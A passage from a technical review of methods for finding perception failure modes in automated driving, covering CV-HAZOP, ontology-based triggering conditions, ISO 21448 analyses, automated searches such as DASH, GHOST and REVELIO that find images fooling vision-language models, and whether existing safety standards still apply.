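In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues carried out the largest study of this kind for computer vision. They modelled vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets one or more objects and reaches a camera, and an algorithm processes the result. They counted anything that causes a loss of information along the way as a hazard. They divided the flow into seven locations with 52 parameters in total and applied 17 guide words to each parameter, which gave 884 combinations. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine experts worked on the study for a year.

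At least three people analysed each location independently, then compared their results. A combination of guide word and parameter could have several meanings or none, and the final list had 947 entries. For example, "no" applied to an object's texture describes a uniform surface without recognisable points, and "spatial periodic" applied to the positions of objects describes a regular row of similar objects that an algorithm may confuse with one another.

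The list was tested on stereo vision, which calculates distances from the differences between two cameras' images. Of the 947 entries, 289 were relevant, 552 were not, and 106 couldn't be judged from the existing images alone. Experts then looked for the relevant hazards in three widely used datasets.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
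| Middlebury 2014 (indoor) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

An algorithm could do well on any of these datasets without encountering most of the listed hazards. The experts outlined the areas the hazards affected in the images, and all six algorithms tested had error rates there 1.05 to 2.23 times as high as in the image as a whole. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas didn't explain the difference.

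The figures for KITTI are less reliable because its ground truth comes from a laser scanner, which has trouble with many of the same things as the cameras, such as reflections and very dark materials. Ground truth was available for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those in the outlined areas. A dataset can therefore lack labels in the areas where a detector is most likely to fail.

A follow-up by Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, corrected a weakness of the original list, whose entries were so general that different analysts understood them differently. For stereo vision, they rewrote the relevant entries as specific descriptions of what an image must show and removed duplicates, leaving 117. Across five families of datasets they found 48 of these. Another 50 appeared in none, including a cracked lens and a cloud of leaves that obscures the whole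 scene. (The rest were presumably among the entries they set aside because of missing ground truth, small affected areas or disagreement between experts.)

The number of relevant hazards had fallen from 289 to 117 for much the same task, mostly because of how the analysts worded and merged the entries. A statement such as "our tests cover 41% of known hazards" therefore means little without the list it refers to. Covering each entry once is also a modest goal. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) considers full coverage of CV-HAZOP as a measure of test data but warns that the number of combinations explodes.

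CV-HAZOP has since grown to more than 1,000 entries, as Zendel (2023) reports in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*. Its original model has no location for a text query, so analysts would have to add one before applying CV-HAZOP to an open-vocabulary detector. If that location had four parameters, such as the query list's length, wording, source and time of last change, the 17 guide words would produce 68 more combinations to discuss.

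### Generating triggering conditions from an ontology

Analysts can derive many triggering conditions by rule from an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of thing in a field and how they relate, rather than using guide words to think of deviations. *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses one ontology of things in traffic that can disturb perception and another of the stages of perception, from receiving light to tracking a target. Each triggering condition then combines a source, the stage it affects and the effect.

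In their account of a 2016 Tesla crash, for example, the source is a white trailer against a bright sky, the stage is feature extraction from the image, and the effect is a missed object. To find new triggering conditions, they pair each property of a source with each stage, assume the property has its worst plausible value, and judge how much harm that would do. A carton's surface material affects how much laser light it reflects, so a carton with very low reflectivity is a possible triggering condition for lidar.

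They applied the method to a self-driving road sweeper with one front camera and two lidars. An earlier STPA had given them 16 hazardous events, of which they used two: the sweeper fails to avoid an obstacle, or it fails to stop for a pedestrian. Seven sources, among them pedestrians, leaves and rain, produced 87 triggering conditions. They tested 20 of these on a campus road:

| Result | Conditions |
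|---|---|
| Near collision, prevented by the safety driver | 2 |
| Risky behaviour after a wrong classification | 6 |
| Hesitant braking for a pedestrian | 5 |
| Unintended but harmless behaviour | 2 |
| No effect | 5 |

The six wrong classifications show how a fault in one sensor's output can lead to the wrong manoeuvre even when another sensor works. When a pedestrian squatted at the roadside, the camera didn't recognise them as a person. The lidar detected something, but the sweeper treated it as a fixed obstacle and steered around it instead of stopping, which is dangerous if the pedestrian moves. When fallen leaves covered part of the camera, the sweeper kept driving normally because it had no way to check whether its sensors were working.

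Fifteen of the 20 conditions were effective, which is a high yield, but Xing and colleagues chose those 20 as typical, so the rate among the other 67 may be higher or lower. They acknowledge that some of the conditions the method generates may not be real. A condition remains "potential" until engineers compare the system's performance with and without it, as *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) proposes, and find an effect.

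The method works best where physics determines what happens. Xing and colleagues can explain how rain scatters a laser beam, but they call a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm impractical and assume that it fails when features are missing. No one would have predicted from that assumption how strongly YOLO-World's misses depend on the wording of a general query, since the images and their features stayed the same when the wording changed.

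### A worked analysis under ISO 21448

ISO 21448 recommends methods for finding functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) applies several of them to a trajectory planner, the software that calculates a car's path, for German motorways. The analysis covers the operational design domain, the system's architecture, its connections to other software, its algorithm, extreme parameter values, conditions known from similar systems, and the road environment. The paper numbers the triggering conditions up to 40, some with several variants, and the insufficiencies up to 14.

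One entry describes a car approaching a traffic jam on a road without a speed limit. The car's planner looks six seconds ahead. If the last stationary vehicle is just beyond that horizon and the car is going fast enough, the car can no longer stop in time. The analysts found this failure by reading the specification, and it can happen without any part malfunctioning. Different methods often led to the same entries, which is mildly reassuring, but the same two people applied every method and may have had the same blind spots each time.

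In Conrad and Schildbach's analysis, the planner's numerical solver sometimes fails to find a path that exists, and they know of no triggering condition for this insufficiency. A neural network that misses a clearly visible tyre is a similar case. Such a failure belongs on the list even though its trigger is unknown.

The analysis of extreme values must leave out most combinations. With 20 parameters that can each be at a minimum or maximum, there are over a million complete combinations but only 760 pairs of extreme values, so Conrad and Schildbach propose testing pairs and keeping the other parameters normal. These tests could miss a danger that requires three extreme values at once. Conrad and Schildbach also stress that the conditions found in this step are only potential ones until someone has run the simulations.

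The study's most important limit for perception is its assumption that the planner receives a complete list of the objects around the car, with their classes and positions. The analysis therefore excludes every error that a detector can make. This is reasonable because the planner is a separate component, but the company that combines the two must then check that the assumption holds. With an open-vocabulary detector, it won't hold for objects that fit none of the names the detector is given.

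### Drafts by language models

These studies take experts a long time, so having a language model write the first draft is appealing. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *DriveSOTIF*. They argue that fault trees and STPA work poorly in unpredictable environments, and they used GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to write captions, questions and answers about perception risks in 1,114 road images from PeSOTIF, the dataset that Zhou and colleagues used to compare detectors. One model checked the others' work, and people reviewed the result. They used the resulting dataset of 5,570 questions and 55,700 answers to train smaller models to describe risks and recommend what the car should do.

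This isn't a complete hazard analysis, because the models comment on risks in a given photograph, while analysts also have to consider scenes that nobody has photographed. Huang and colleagues evaluate the trained models mainly by how closely their answers resemble the reference answers. This method can detect when a model omits a risk that is in the reference, but not when the reference itself omits one. The human review may have caught some of these omissions, though people who check a finished answer tend to notice errors more easily than omissions.

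Judging a drafted hazard analysis requires an error rate and an omission rate. Suppose experts independently list 50 failure modes for the example car, and a language model drafts 60. If 40 of the model's entries match the experts' list, 12 are wrong and 8 are valid additions, its error rate is 12/60 = 20% and its omission rate is 10/50 = 20%. The experts should write their list before seeing the draft, since otherwise they might overlook the same things. They should also choose a system with no published analysis, because a model may have learned a public checklist such as CV-HAZOP and could repeat it without analysing anything. A similarity score measures neither rate, so DriveSOTIF is weak evidence that a language model could replace the experts. The 8 valid additions in this example suggest how a model might help them.

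### What a complete list could mean

A manufacturer may want to claim that its list of failure modes is complete. If this means that the analysts discussed every combination of parameter and guide word, a reviewer can check it against the minutes. The reviewer can also check a claim that every entry on the list has a test. Both claims could be true even if the list omits a failure mode, such as one involving mattresses.

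A claim to have listed every cause of failure is much harder to defend. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) reports the view that engineers can't fully specify perception, so tests of it are incomplete in general. No document states everything that makes a shape in an image a pedestrian, so engineers have no full specification to check the list against. Adee similarly argues that in an open environment one can never rule out complete ignorance, meaning conditions nobody has any idea of.

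The forms an error can take in the output, however, can be listed completely. Suppose the detector returns only boxes, names, scores and times. An error is then a real object in the lane without a report, a report without a real object, or a report that corresponds to a real object but has the wrong box, name, score or time. No other error is possible, whatever lies on the road, because each object or report either has a counterpart or doesn't, and a report contains nothing else that could be wrong. The list would have included the mattress as "a real object without a report" even if nobody had thought of mattresses.

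A manufacturer could therefore claim a complete list of output errors and a systematic but unfinished list of their causes, with an estimate of how often an unlisted cause leads to a miss. Whether the list of output errors is complete depends on the output format. If the engineers add each object's speed to the output, they must add wrong speeds to the list. If they replace the bounding boxes with a vision-language model's free text, the model can make wrong statements about anything, from a truck's indicators to who has right of way, so the list of output errors becomes open-ended too.

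## Finding failure modes by automated search

Guide words and ontologies produce only the failure modes that someone can describe in advance. A program can instead query the model thousands of times and collect the images on which it fails. Three recent methods of this kind, DASH, GHOST and REVELIO, test vision-language models that answer questions about an image, so their findings apply only indirectly to a detector that returns bounding boxes.

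### Searching the web for images that fool a model

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein describe a search for invented objects. The program asks a model "Can you see a leopard in this image?" and looks for photographs without a leopard for which the answer is "yes". One wrong answer could be an accident, so the aim is to find whole groups of similar photographs that produce the same error. The search has five steps:

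1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes where one might expect the object but where it is absent. For a hummingbird, this could be a bird feeder in a garden.
2. An image generator turns each description into a picture, and the program adjusts the generator's inputs until the tested model is likely to answer "yes".
3. For each picture, the program retrieves the 20 most similar photographs from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. It keeps those for which the model answers "yes" and a separate detector, OWLv2, gives the object a score of no more than 0.1.
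4. For each photograph it has kept, it retrieves 50 more, discards near-duplicates and applies the same two tests.
5. It groups the remaining photographs into clusters by similarity.

A simpler version omits the second step and searches with the written descriptions. The full version adjusts each picture in 25 small steps to reduce

L = −log p(yes) − log(1 − p(object))

Here p(yes) is the probability that the model answers "yes", and p(object) is OWLv2's highest score for the object anywhere in the picture. In one example, the object was a pill bottle and the first picture showed slippers next to furniture. p(yes) rose from 0.21 to 0.87 while OWLv2's score stayed at 0.00, so L fell from 1.56 to 0.14. The second term of L keeps the program from simply painting a pill bottle into the picture. Doing so might have raised p(yes) to 0.99, but with an OWLv2 score of 0.9, L would have been 2.31.

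Augustin and colleagues ran both versions for 380 kinds of object on three models, PaliGemma and two variants of LLaVA-NeXT. The six runs found over 19,000 clusters with about 950,000 images, counting an image twice if two runs found it. The optimised pictures led to more clusters than the written descriptions did (3,895 compared with 1,892 for PaliGemma).

They also led to stranger ones. One search for "leopard" began with a description of cracks and fissures in a rock. The optimisation produced a picture of beads, and the retrieval then found real photographs of beads in which PaliGemma reported a leopard. An analyst would have had no reason to list beads as a trigger for leopards. Augustin and colleagues point out that some spotted beads are called "leopard beads", which may have contributed to the error, although the beads in these photographs are of a different type. PaliGemma also reported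 sausages in photographs of baobab trees and apples in photographs of wellington boots. For the examples that Augustin and colleagues examined, the most similar images in COCO and in Objects365, another widely used dataset, did not trigger the errors, so a test on those datasets would have missed them.

The search found the most images for the rarest objects, 506 per object on average. Engineers who want the example car to detect unusual obstacles would add rare names such as "kayak" to its list, and these names may produce the most invented objects. Part of the effect could come from OWLv2, if it also recognises rare objects less reliably.

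Many of the images fooled models that were not used in the search. Llama 3.2-VL answered "yes" to 11% of them on average, and Qwen2-VL to 18% or 19%, depending on its size. Prismatic answered "yes" to 60% with one vision encoder and 43% with another, but with the second it also recognised fewer of the objects that were present (77% instead of 83%). All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

The wording of the question also affected how often a model repeated its error. PaliGemma's developers had trained it with the question "Is [object] in the image?". When asked that question, it repeated its error on only 31% of the images the search had found for it, compared with 87% when asked "Can a [object] be seen in the image?". Training had reduced the error mainly for the wording it used.

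### Repairing a model with the images that fooled it

Augustin and colleagues then trained PaliGemma to answer "no" to the images they had found, mixing in twice as many images that did contain the object. On clusters held out of training, where every image had originally fooled the model, the share of correct answers rose from 0% to 77.7%. But the share of objects the model recognised in images from Objects365 fell from 69.0% to 56.6%, probably because the objects were prominent in the training images but often small in Objects365.

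When they replaced some of the training images with ones from Objects365 itself, recognition on that dataset rose to 73.0%, and accuracy on the held-out clusters was 57.6%. On DASH-B, a benchmark they built from their findings, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0%. On three existing benchmarks for invented objects, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.8 to +2.2 percentage points.

An engineer who repaired a car's model this way would need to check afterwards how well it detects small and distant objects. The first version of the training made the model report fewer nonexistent objects but miss more real ones, which could make a car less safe overall.

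### One model as the judge of another

The search depends on OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, to decide whether an object is absent. OWLv2 can make two kinds of error, which have different consequences. The table covers images for which the tested model answered "yes".

| In the image | OWLv2's score | The search | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leopard | Low | Keeps the image | It correctly records an invented object |
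| A leopard | Low | Keeps the image | It records a correct answer as an error |
| No leopard | High | Discards the image | It overlooks an invented object |
| A leopard | High | Discards the image | It correctly ignores the answer |

Augustin and colleagues looked at ten images for each of the 380 objects to find out how common the cases in the second row are. The object was present in 5.2% of the images, and 7.8% were ambiguous, for example because nobody could tell a barn from a house in an aerial photograph. Most errors came from a few kinds of object. OWLv2 missed tiny mountain bikes and plush mice, but also pots and taps in plain view.

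The 5.2% is a good result by the field's standards. POPE, a popular benchmark for invented objects, relies on COCO's human labels. When Augustin and colleagues inspected PaliGemma's 137 supposed errors on it, 25.5% of the images contained the object and 22.6% were ambiguous. However, the 5.2% comes from only one of the six runs, the one for PaliGemma with optimised pictures. It also weights each kind of object equally, however many images the search found for it, so it isn't the exact share of wrong images even in that run.

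The check provides no evidence about the third row, because it covered only images that the search had kept. Suppose a model reports a bicycle in 20 of 1,000 images that contain none, and OWLv2 gives "bicycle" a score above 0.1 in 12 of those 20. The search then records 8 errors and discards the 12 on which both models agree. Both kinds of model usually learn from captioned web images, so they may well make some of the same mistakes. In a car that uses one model to confirm another's reports, the discarded errors would be more dangerous than the recorded ones, because the second model would have confirmed them.

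A low threshold reduces the number of correct answers that the search counts as errors, but it also discards more of the shared errors. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold could be a limitation with the most advanced models. Engineers could have people inspect a sample of the discarded images, or they could use recordings from a car with lidar. If the car's own detector were OWLv2, they would need a different judge.

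Missed objects are harder to find this way. Augustin and colleagues also tried the reverse search, looking for images in which an object is visible but the model answers "no". They found some clusters, but OWLv2 was less reliable at confirming that an object was present than that it was absent, and they recommend replacing it for larger experiments. DASH therefore provides evidence mostly about errors that would cause needless braking, and little about missed obstacles that a car would hit.

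### Images built to cause errors

DASH uses generated pictures only to find real photographs, whereas *GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the generated pictures themselves. It starts with a COCO photograph that doesn't contain a chosen object and alters the photograph's vector representation until the model is likely to answer "yes" when asked if the object is there. An image generator then redraws the photograph from the altered vector. In one case the stem of a banana came to resemble the edge of a knife, and several models reported a knife.

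For Qwen2.5-VL, this produced a misleading picture from 2,816 of 9,423 photographs, or 29.9%. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues ran DASH on 118,000 COCO images for comparison, its two versions found 42 and 57 errors. But they allowed up to four attempts to turn each photograph into an error, whereas DASH could only find errors among existing photographs. The 29.9% therefore measures how easily someone can construct a misleading picture rather than how often a camera would take one.

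The pictures that fooled Qwen2.5-VL also fooled GPT-4o 66.5% of the time, so the weakness isn't limited to one model. GHOST also uses OWLv2 as its judge. In a separate check by people, 89% of responses agreed that the object was absent. The other 11% matter because the method makes a picture look more like the object, and at some point the picture does show the object, as when a banana stem is changed so much that it becomes a blade.

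Generated pictures can also cause errors through flaws that no camera would produce, just as the blank ovals in Mütze and colleagues' street scenes attracted a detector. An engineer who finds such an error should look for a real photograph that causes it too, or build the scene and photograph it. DASH avoids this problem by using images from the web, but these include cartoons and video game scenes that a car would never encounter.

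A search can also vary the question instead of the image. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to write questions that the tested model gets wrong. Its questions become harder as training progresses, covering finer details and combining several skills, such as counting and judging positions. For a detector, the equivalent would be a search for query lists and wordings that make it fail.

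### Searching combinations of readable conditions

A cluster of photographs still needs a description before an engineer can write it into a safety analysis. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, start from the descriptions instead. Their method, REVELIO, has a fixed stock of concepts, such as "cyclist", "fog", "green light" or "container 2 to 4 metres ahead", and creates images to match. A failure mode is a set of concepts C for which the model usually gives a wrong answer:

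f(C) = P(wrong answer | the image contains C) ≥ τ

They set the threshold τ to 60% and estimated f(C) from five images, so three wrong answers out of five make a failure mode.

The driving experiments used 30 concepts and the CARLA simulator. The model receives one image and its speed, 15 mph (6.7 m/s), and must choose between an emergency stop, slowing down and continuing. Rules based on the type and distance of the objects determine the right answer, so no detector is needed to identify what is in the image. The indoor-robot experiments used 33 concepts and an image generator that draws kitchens. The model answers questions about hazards, such as whether broken glass could cut a child.

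Thirty concepts form about a billion possible sets, while the budget of 1,000 questions is enough for 200 sets. A beam search spends this budget step by step. It tests single concepts, keeps five, adds one more concept to each, keeps the best five of the results and continues up to sets of five. To choose what to keep, it calculates

value of C = f(C) − λ × (greatest similarity to a set already kept)

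The similarity of two sets is the number of concepts they share divided by the number of distinct concepts across the two sets. For example, {cone, far, wet road} and {cone, far, fog} share two of four concepts, so their similarity is 0.5. With λ = 0.5, a set with this similarity and a failure rate of 80% has a value of 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, which ranks it below an unrelated set with a failure rate of 60%. This prevents the search from testing only variations of one failure.

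The alternative uses half the budget for a beam search and then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the failure rate of untested sets and the uncertainty of each prediction. At each step, the program samples failure rates from the model, tests a set with a high sampled rate, and updates the model with the result. Sets with uncertain predictions sometimes get high sampled rates, so the search also reaches combinations unlike those already tested.

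The table gives the share of tested sets that met the definition of a failure mode. The only baseline is a search that picks sets at random.

| Model | Driving: random | Driving: beam | Driving: Gaussian process | Indoor: random | Indoor: beam | Indoor: Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (medium thinking) | 1.5% | 6.5% | 10.5% | 0.5% | 13.2% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0% | 24.0% | 27.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 5.5% |
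| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 48.0% | 60.5% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.0% | 41.0% | 51.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 27.5% | 42.0% | 52.5% | 0.0% | 6.1% | 1.0% |

Guided search helps most where failures are rare. For Claude Haiku in driving, randomly chosen sets already exposed plenty of failures. The ten driving sets that were worst for Gemini also caused errors in the other four models 76% to 88% of the time, compared with 17% to 45% for random sets, so these models share weaknesses.

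### How well the findings hold up

Chaudhary and colleagues retested the ten worst sets from each search, using 20 new images per set. In driving, the failures recurred. On the sets found with the Gaussian process, the models failed on 94% to 100% of the images, depending on the model. Indoors, many failures did not recur. The beam search on Claude Sonnet had found well over ten failure modes, but the model failed on only about 2% of the new images for that search's ten worst sets.

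Five images are too few to measure a failure rate. A set with a true failure rate of 20% will produce at least three failures in five images about 6% of the time, so about 12 of 200 such sets would be mistaken for failure modes. Chance could explain several of the indoor figures, but not the one for Claude Sonnet, because a set with a true rate of 2% would produce at least three failures only about once in 13,000 attempts. Something about the images or questions must have changed between the search and the second test.

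With ten images per set, and therefore half as many sets, the Gaussian process found failure modes in 4.5% of driving sets for Gemini, down from 10.5%. The beam search indoors found none. (For the same search with five images, the paper gives 13.2% in one place and 24.7% in another.)

The indoor answers are also uncertain because a generated image may not match its description. Two reviewers from the research team examined 200 indoor images, on which the model had given 21 wrong answers. They attributed 4 of these to faulty images and 7 to debatable labels, and judged the other 10 to be clear errors by the model. Most of the debatable labels were for scenes with a covered socket near a toddler, where the cover was hard to see.

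Even clear errors would affect a vehicle in different ways. Gemini classed a cyclist as too far away to require a stop and recommended slowing down, and the simulated car hit the cyclist. Claude Sonnet recommended an emergency stop for a distant barrier in fog. REVELIO counts both as wrong answers, so its failure rates, like the combined hallucination rate of Mahawatta Dona and colleagues, don't separate errors by their consequences.

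The number of failure modes also depends on how one counts them, as it did with CV-HAZOP. The list for Claude Haiku has separate entries for a bus stop under clouds and a bus stop in clear sunshine. They share one of three concepts, so their score on the paper's diversity measure (1 minus similarity) is 0.67 out of a maximum of 1. But the weather evidently made little difference, and an engineer would probably treat the two entries as one failure.

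Random sets are also an easy baseline to beat. Thirty concepts give 30 single concepts and 435 pairs, and 200 tests would cover almost half of these. Many of the failure modes in the paper's lists contain only one or two concepts, so testing small sets systematically might have found many of them without guided search.

### Weak groups in labelled data

When engineers already have labelled images, they can search the results of an ordinary test for groups of objects on which the detector does unusually badly. For example, a detector that misses 5% of objects overall might miss 20% of pedestrians pushing something. To find such groups, a program represents each labelled object as a vector, groups similar vectors, calculates the miss rate in each group and tries to describe the worst groups in words. According to Augustin and colleagues, Metzen and colleagues used a related method to find rare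 subgroups on which image classifiers make systematic errors, by generating images that varied an object's colour and size, the background and the weather.

A search over many groups will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a detector misses 5% of 40,000 objects, entirely at random, and a program divides the objects into 1,000 groups of 40. The chance that a given group contains eight or more misses, a rate of at least 20%, is about 0.07%. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 groups looks this bad is about 50%. The engineers should therefore measure the miss rate again on objects that the search did not use. The second test of REVELIO's worst sets did this with new images.

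The other difficulty is describing the group in words. *PRIME* (2023) reports that existing methods sometimes produce incoherent descriptions of failures, and proposes a method whose descriptions are more coherent and specific. A vague description such as "objects in the street" would be useless to an engineer, because it would cover thousands of objects that the detector finds reliably.

A clear description can still leave the cause unknown. In REVELIO's driving tests, Town02, one of CARLA's maps, was among the five concepts most strongly associated with errors for every model and setting in that comparison. But Town02 isn't a condition on any real road. Chaudhary and colleagues suspect that its visual style pushes the models towards "continue". The cause could be its textures, its narrow streets or something else that can't be identified from the map's name.

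The best way to find what causes a cluster of errors is to change one thing at a time. An engineer could give Town02 the textures of another map, or replace the beads in a photograph with pebbles of the same colours, and see whether the error disappears. If no single change removes it, engineers can still use the cluster's images to retest the model after an update, but they can't tell which new images belong to the cluster, so they can't instruct a car to avoid the conditions that cause the error.

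### From a finding to a rate on the road

As with the tyres on wet roads at dusk, the rate of failures depends on both how often a condition occurs and how often the model fails in it. A search can estimate how often the model fails, at least if someone retests the finding on new images, but not how often the condition occurs. Suppose a search finds that the example car falsely reports a pedestrian in 96% of encounters with a traffic cone under a tarpaulin. If the car encounters such a cone every 10,000 km, it will make this error about every 10,400 km, but if it encounters one every million kilometres, the finding hardly matters.

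The failure rate in a search depends mostly on how the program chose the images. PaliGemma 2 reported absent objects in 2.7% of the cases on POPE, but in 59.1% on DASH-B, where every image without the object had already led two other models to report it. Gemini's average error rate in the driving test was 9.5% when REVELIO picked sets at random and 22.8% when the Gaussian process picked them. Even the 9.5% isn't a rate for real driving, because random sets put a container a few metres in front of the car far more often than one appears there on a real road. Each method also tests single images, so none of them shows whether an error would last long enough to cause a collision.

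A search that finds nothing doesn't provide an upper bound on the failure rate either. The statistical bounds for tests without failures require trials that represent driving conditions on the road, and the inputs in a search are deliberately unrepresentative. Augustin and colleagues state that their method cannot find every systematic error, since some kinds of image are scarce even among billions. A better search program might also find errors in a model that passed an earlier search.

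Engineers would have to use recordings from the road to turn a finding into a rate. They could look for every scene with a covered cone, count how often such scenes occur per kilometre, and run the detector on all of them or on a random sample. The recordings must include scenes that the detector handled correctly, because a collection of only its failures would give a failure rate of 100% for any condition.

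## Whether existing safety categories still apply

When engineers discover that the example car fails to detect mattresses, they must decide which safety procedures apply. The two main standards for road vehicles are ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies. Some researchers doubt that either standard still fits when the car relies on a vision-language model.

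### Scope and guidance

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues claim that driving features built on vision-language models fall outside the scope of both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 because the standards give little concrete guidance on how to verify and validate such features. They cite a 2018 analysis of ISO 26262 by Salay and colleagues, and they refer to ISO 21448 by the designation of its 2019 forerunner. Both the analysis and the forerunner are older than the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, a supplement for AI published in 2024 as *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. UL, a company that tests and certifies products, claims more narrowly that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 addresses the malfunctions and development process specific to machine-learning models.

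ISO explicitly places functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms within the scope of ISO 21448. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept this, but they criticise the standard for lacking the concepts needed to identify and evaluate hazardous errors. They add that it recommends analysing a system's architecture without providing a concrete method, and that its guidance on judging severity isn't detailed. Both papers therefore find too little guidance in the standard. They disagree only about its scope, and the standard's text supports Czarnecki and Kuwajima on that point.

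A manufacturer might skip the analysis if it believed that ISO 21448 didn't cover its model. If the standard does cover the model, the manufacturer has to do the analysis and develop the missing methods itself.

### The case for keeping the categories

The argument for keeping the two categories has three premises:

1. Every hazard that the detector's behaviour causes comes from a malfunction or a functional insufficiency.
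2. Engineers can tell which of the two they are dealing with.
3. Knowing which one it is points them to a remedy.

If all three hold, an unfamiliar kind of error needs no new top-level category, however strange it looks.

### One category for almost everything

The first premise is true almost by definition. When a car behaves dangerously, either some part has departed from its specification because of a fault, or none has. If none has, the specification is inadequate or the technology doesn't perform well enough, and ISO 21448 counts both as functional insufficiencies. The premise needs some exceptions, because the standard excludes attacks, deliberate abuse and harm caused directly by the technology, such as a lidar beam injuring someone's eye.

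Nearly all of the model's errors fall into the same category, functional insufficiency. This category includes detecting a bicycle that isn't there, reporting a mattress as a "cardboard box" and missing a tyre because of one word in the query. If engineers put 997 of 1,000 detector errors in this category, they would learn very little about those errors.

But the division mainly helps allocate work. Engineers can tell from it that checking the camera's wiring won't stop the car from missing mattresses. For anything more specific, they need finer categories, such as inadequate specification and inadequate performance.

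Many failures also fall into this category for reasons that have little to do with AI. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers and standards separate AI from other technology too strictly. Much of the uncertainty comes from the open world, in which developers can't foresee every situation. A vehicle using radar with hand-written rules for ignoring stationary objects might also hit the mattress. They consider a narrower set of issues specific to AI: the properties of training data, the difficulty of understanding a model's inner workings, and large changes in output after slight changes in input. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) offers some support for this view. It proposes statistical methods that apply largely regardless of the technology, with extra care for machine learning on matters such as overfitting,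 where a model fits its training data too closely.

Another objection is that "detect any object" has no complete specification. A leaf is an object, and perhaps a cloud of steam is too. Without a complete specification, nobody can say whether a detector that ignores a plastic bag has failed. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report on AI in safety functions across industries. According to the report, a vague specification can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because the specification determines what the safety function is.

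For obstacle avoidance, engineers can solve much of this problem by specifying size and position instead of class. They might require the detector to report every solid object at least 15 cm high and 20 cm wide that lies in the lane between 5 and 80 m ahead. Anyone can then check whether a particular mattress counts by measuring. Engineers can also see from the requirement, before the car has driven anywhere, that the five-name query list doesn't cover every object of that size.

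A requirement like this still has problems. A metal bracket 10 cm high can burst a tyre, while an empty carton that meets both dimensions may be harmless. The engineers must also state how often and for how long the detector may miss something. Size and position aren't enough for every task. For example, predicting whether someone will step into the road requires recognising a person. Even so, engineers can measure a detector against such a requirement and can discover that the requirement is wrong, which is enough to support the first premise.

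### Telling a malfunction from an insufficiency

In the car's log, a missed tyre looks the same whether a memory chip failed, a programmer made a mistake or the model gave the tyre a low score. If the car has stored the exact image and its detector always gives the same output for the same image, engineers can replay it:

| Result of the replay | Likely cause | Category |
|---|---|---|
| An identical computer with the same software finds the tyre | A hardware fault in the car's computer | Malfunction |
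| The car's software misses the tyre on any computer, but the developers' original version finds it | A bug introduced when someone adapted the model for the car | Malfunction |
| Every version misses the tyre | The model, its query or its threshold | Functional insufficiency |

The test can't reveal a defect in the camera, because the stored image already contains the defect's effects. To find one, the engineers would need a picture of the same scene from another camera.

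Some causes belong in both categories. Suppose a bug in the training program discards every photograph taken after dark, and the detector performs badly at night. The bug is a systematic software fault, and the poor performance is a functional insufficiency. Engineers can record both, at different points in the causal chain. The second premise is false only if each error must have exactly one category.

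They can also settle much of the question in advance by dividing up the components. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, describes this as a first step in which engineers define the parts to which ISO 26262 still applies and the parts for which ISO/PAS 8800 must adapt it. In the example car, the camera driver and the image-resizing code would remain ordinary software, while the trained weights would need the adapted rules.

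The query list is harder to classify. Nolte and colleagues quote the ISO/PAS 8800 definition of an AI model, which requires that human knowledge not completely define the model. People write the whole query list, so it isn't an AI model by itself, but engineers still have to test it together with the weights.

### Remedies without retraining

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the usual remedies for functional insufficiencies: modifying the function or the sensor requirements, adding redundancy, and adding fail-safe mechanisms such as automatic emergency braking. The obvious modification for a weak detector is to retrain it, but a company that buys a finished model may be unable to do so.

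Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, point out in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* that a carmaker using a general-purpose language model controls neither its training data nor its training. The carmaker can choose another model, write instructions for the one it has, or monitor the output while the car is driving. Instructions are a doubtful safeguard because the same model that may misbehave also has to follow them. Feakins and colleagues conclude that the solutions in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are still incomplete for language models that control vehicles.

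However, ISO 21448 has never depended on retraining, since its measures include restricting the function and handing control back to the driver. If the example car misses tyres at dusk, its engineers can reword the query, lower the threshold, add a lidar or limit the car's speed in poor light, all without access to the weights. Each change needs new tests, but so does retraining. Retraining PaliGemma led to fewer invented objects but more missed ones.

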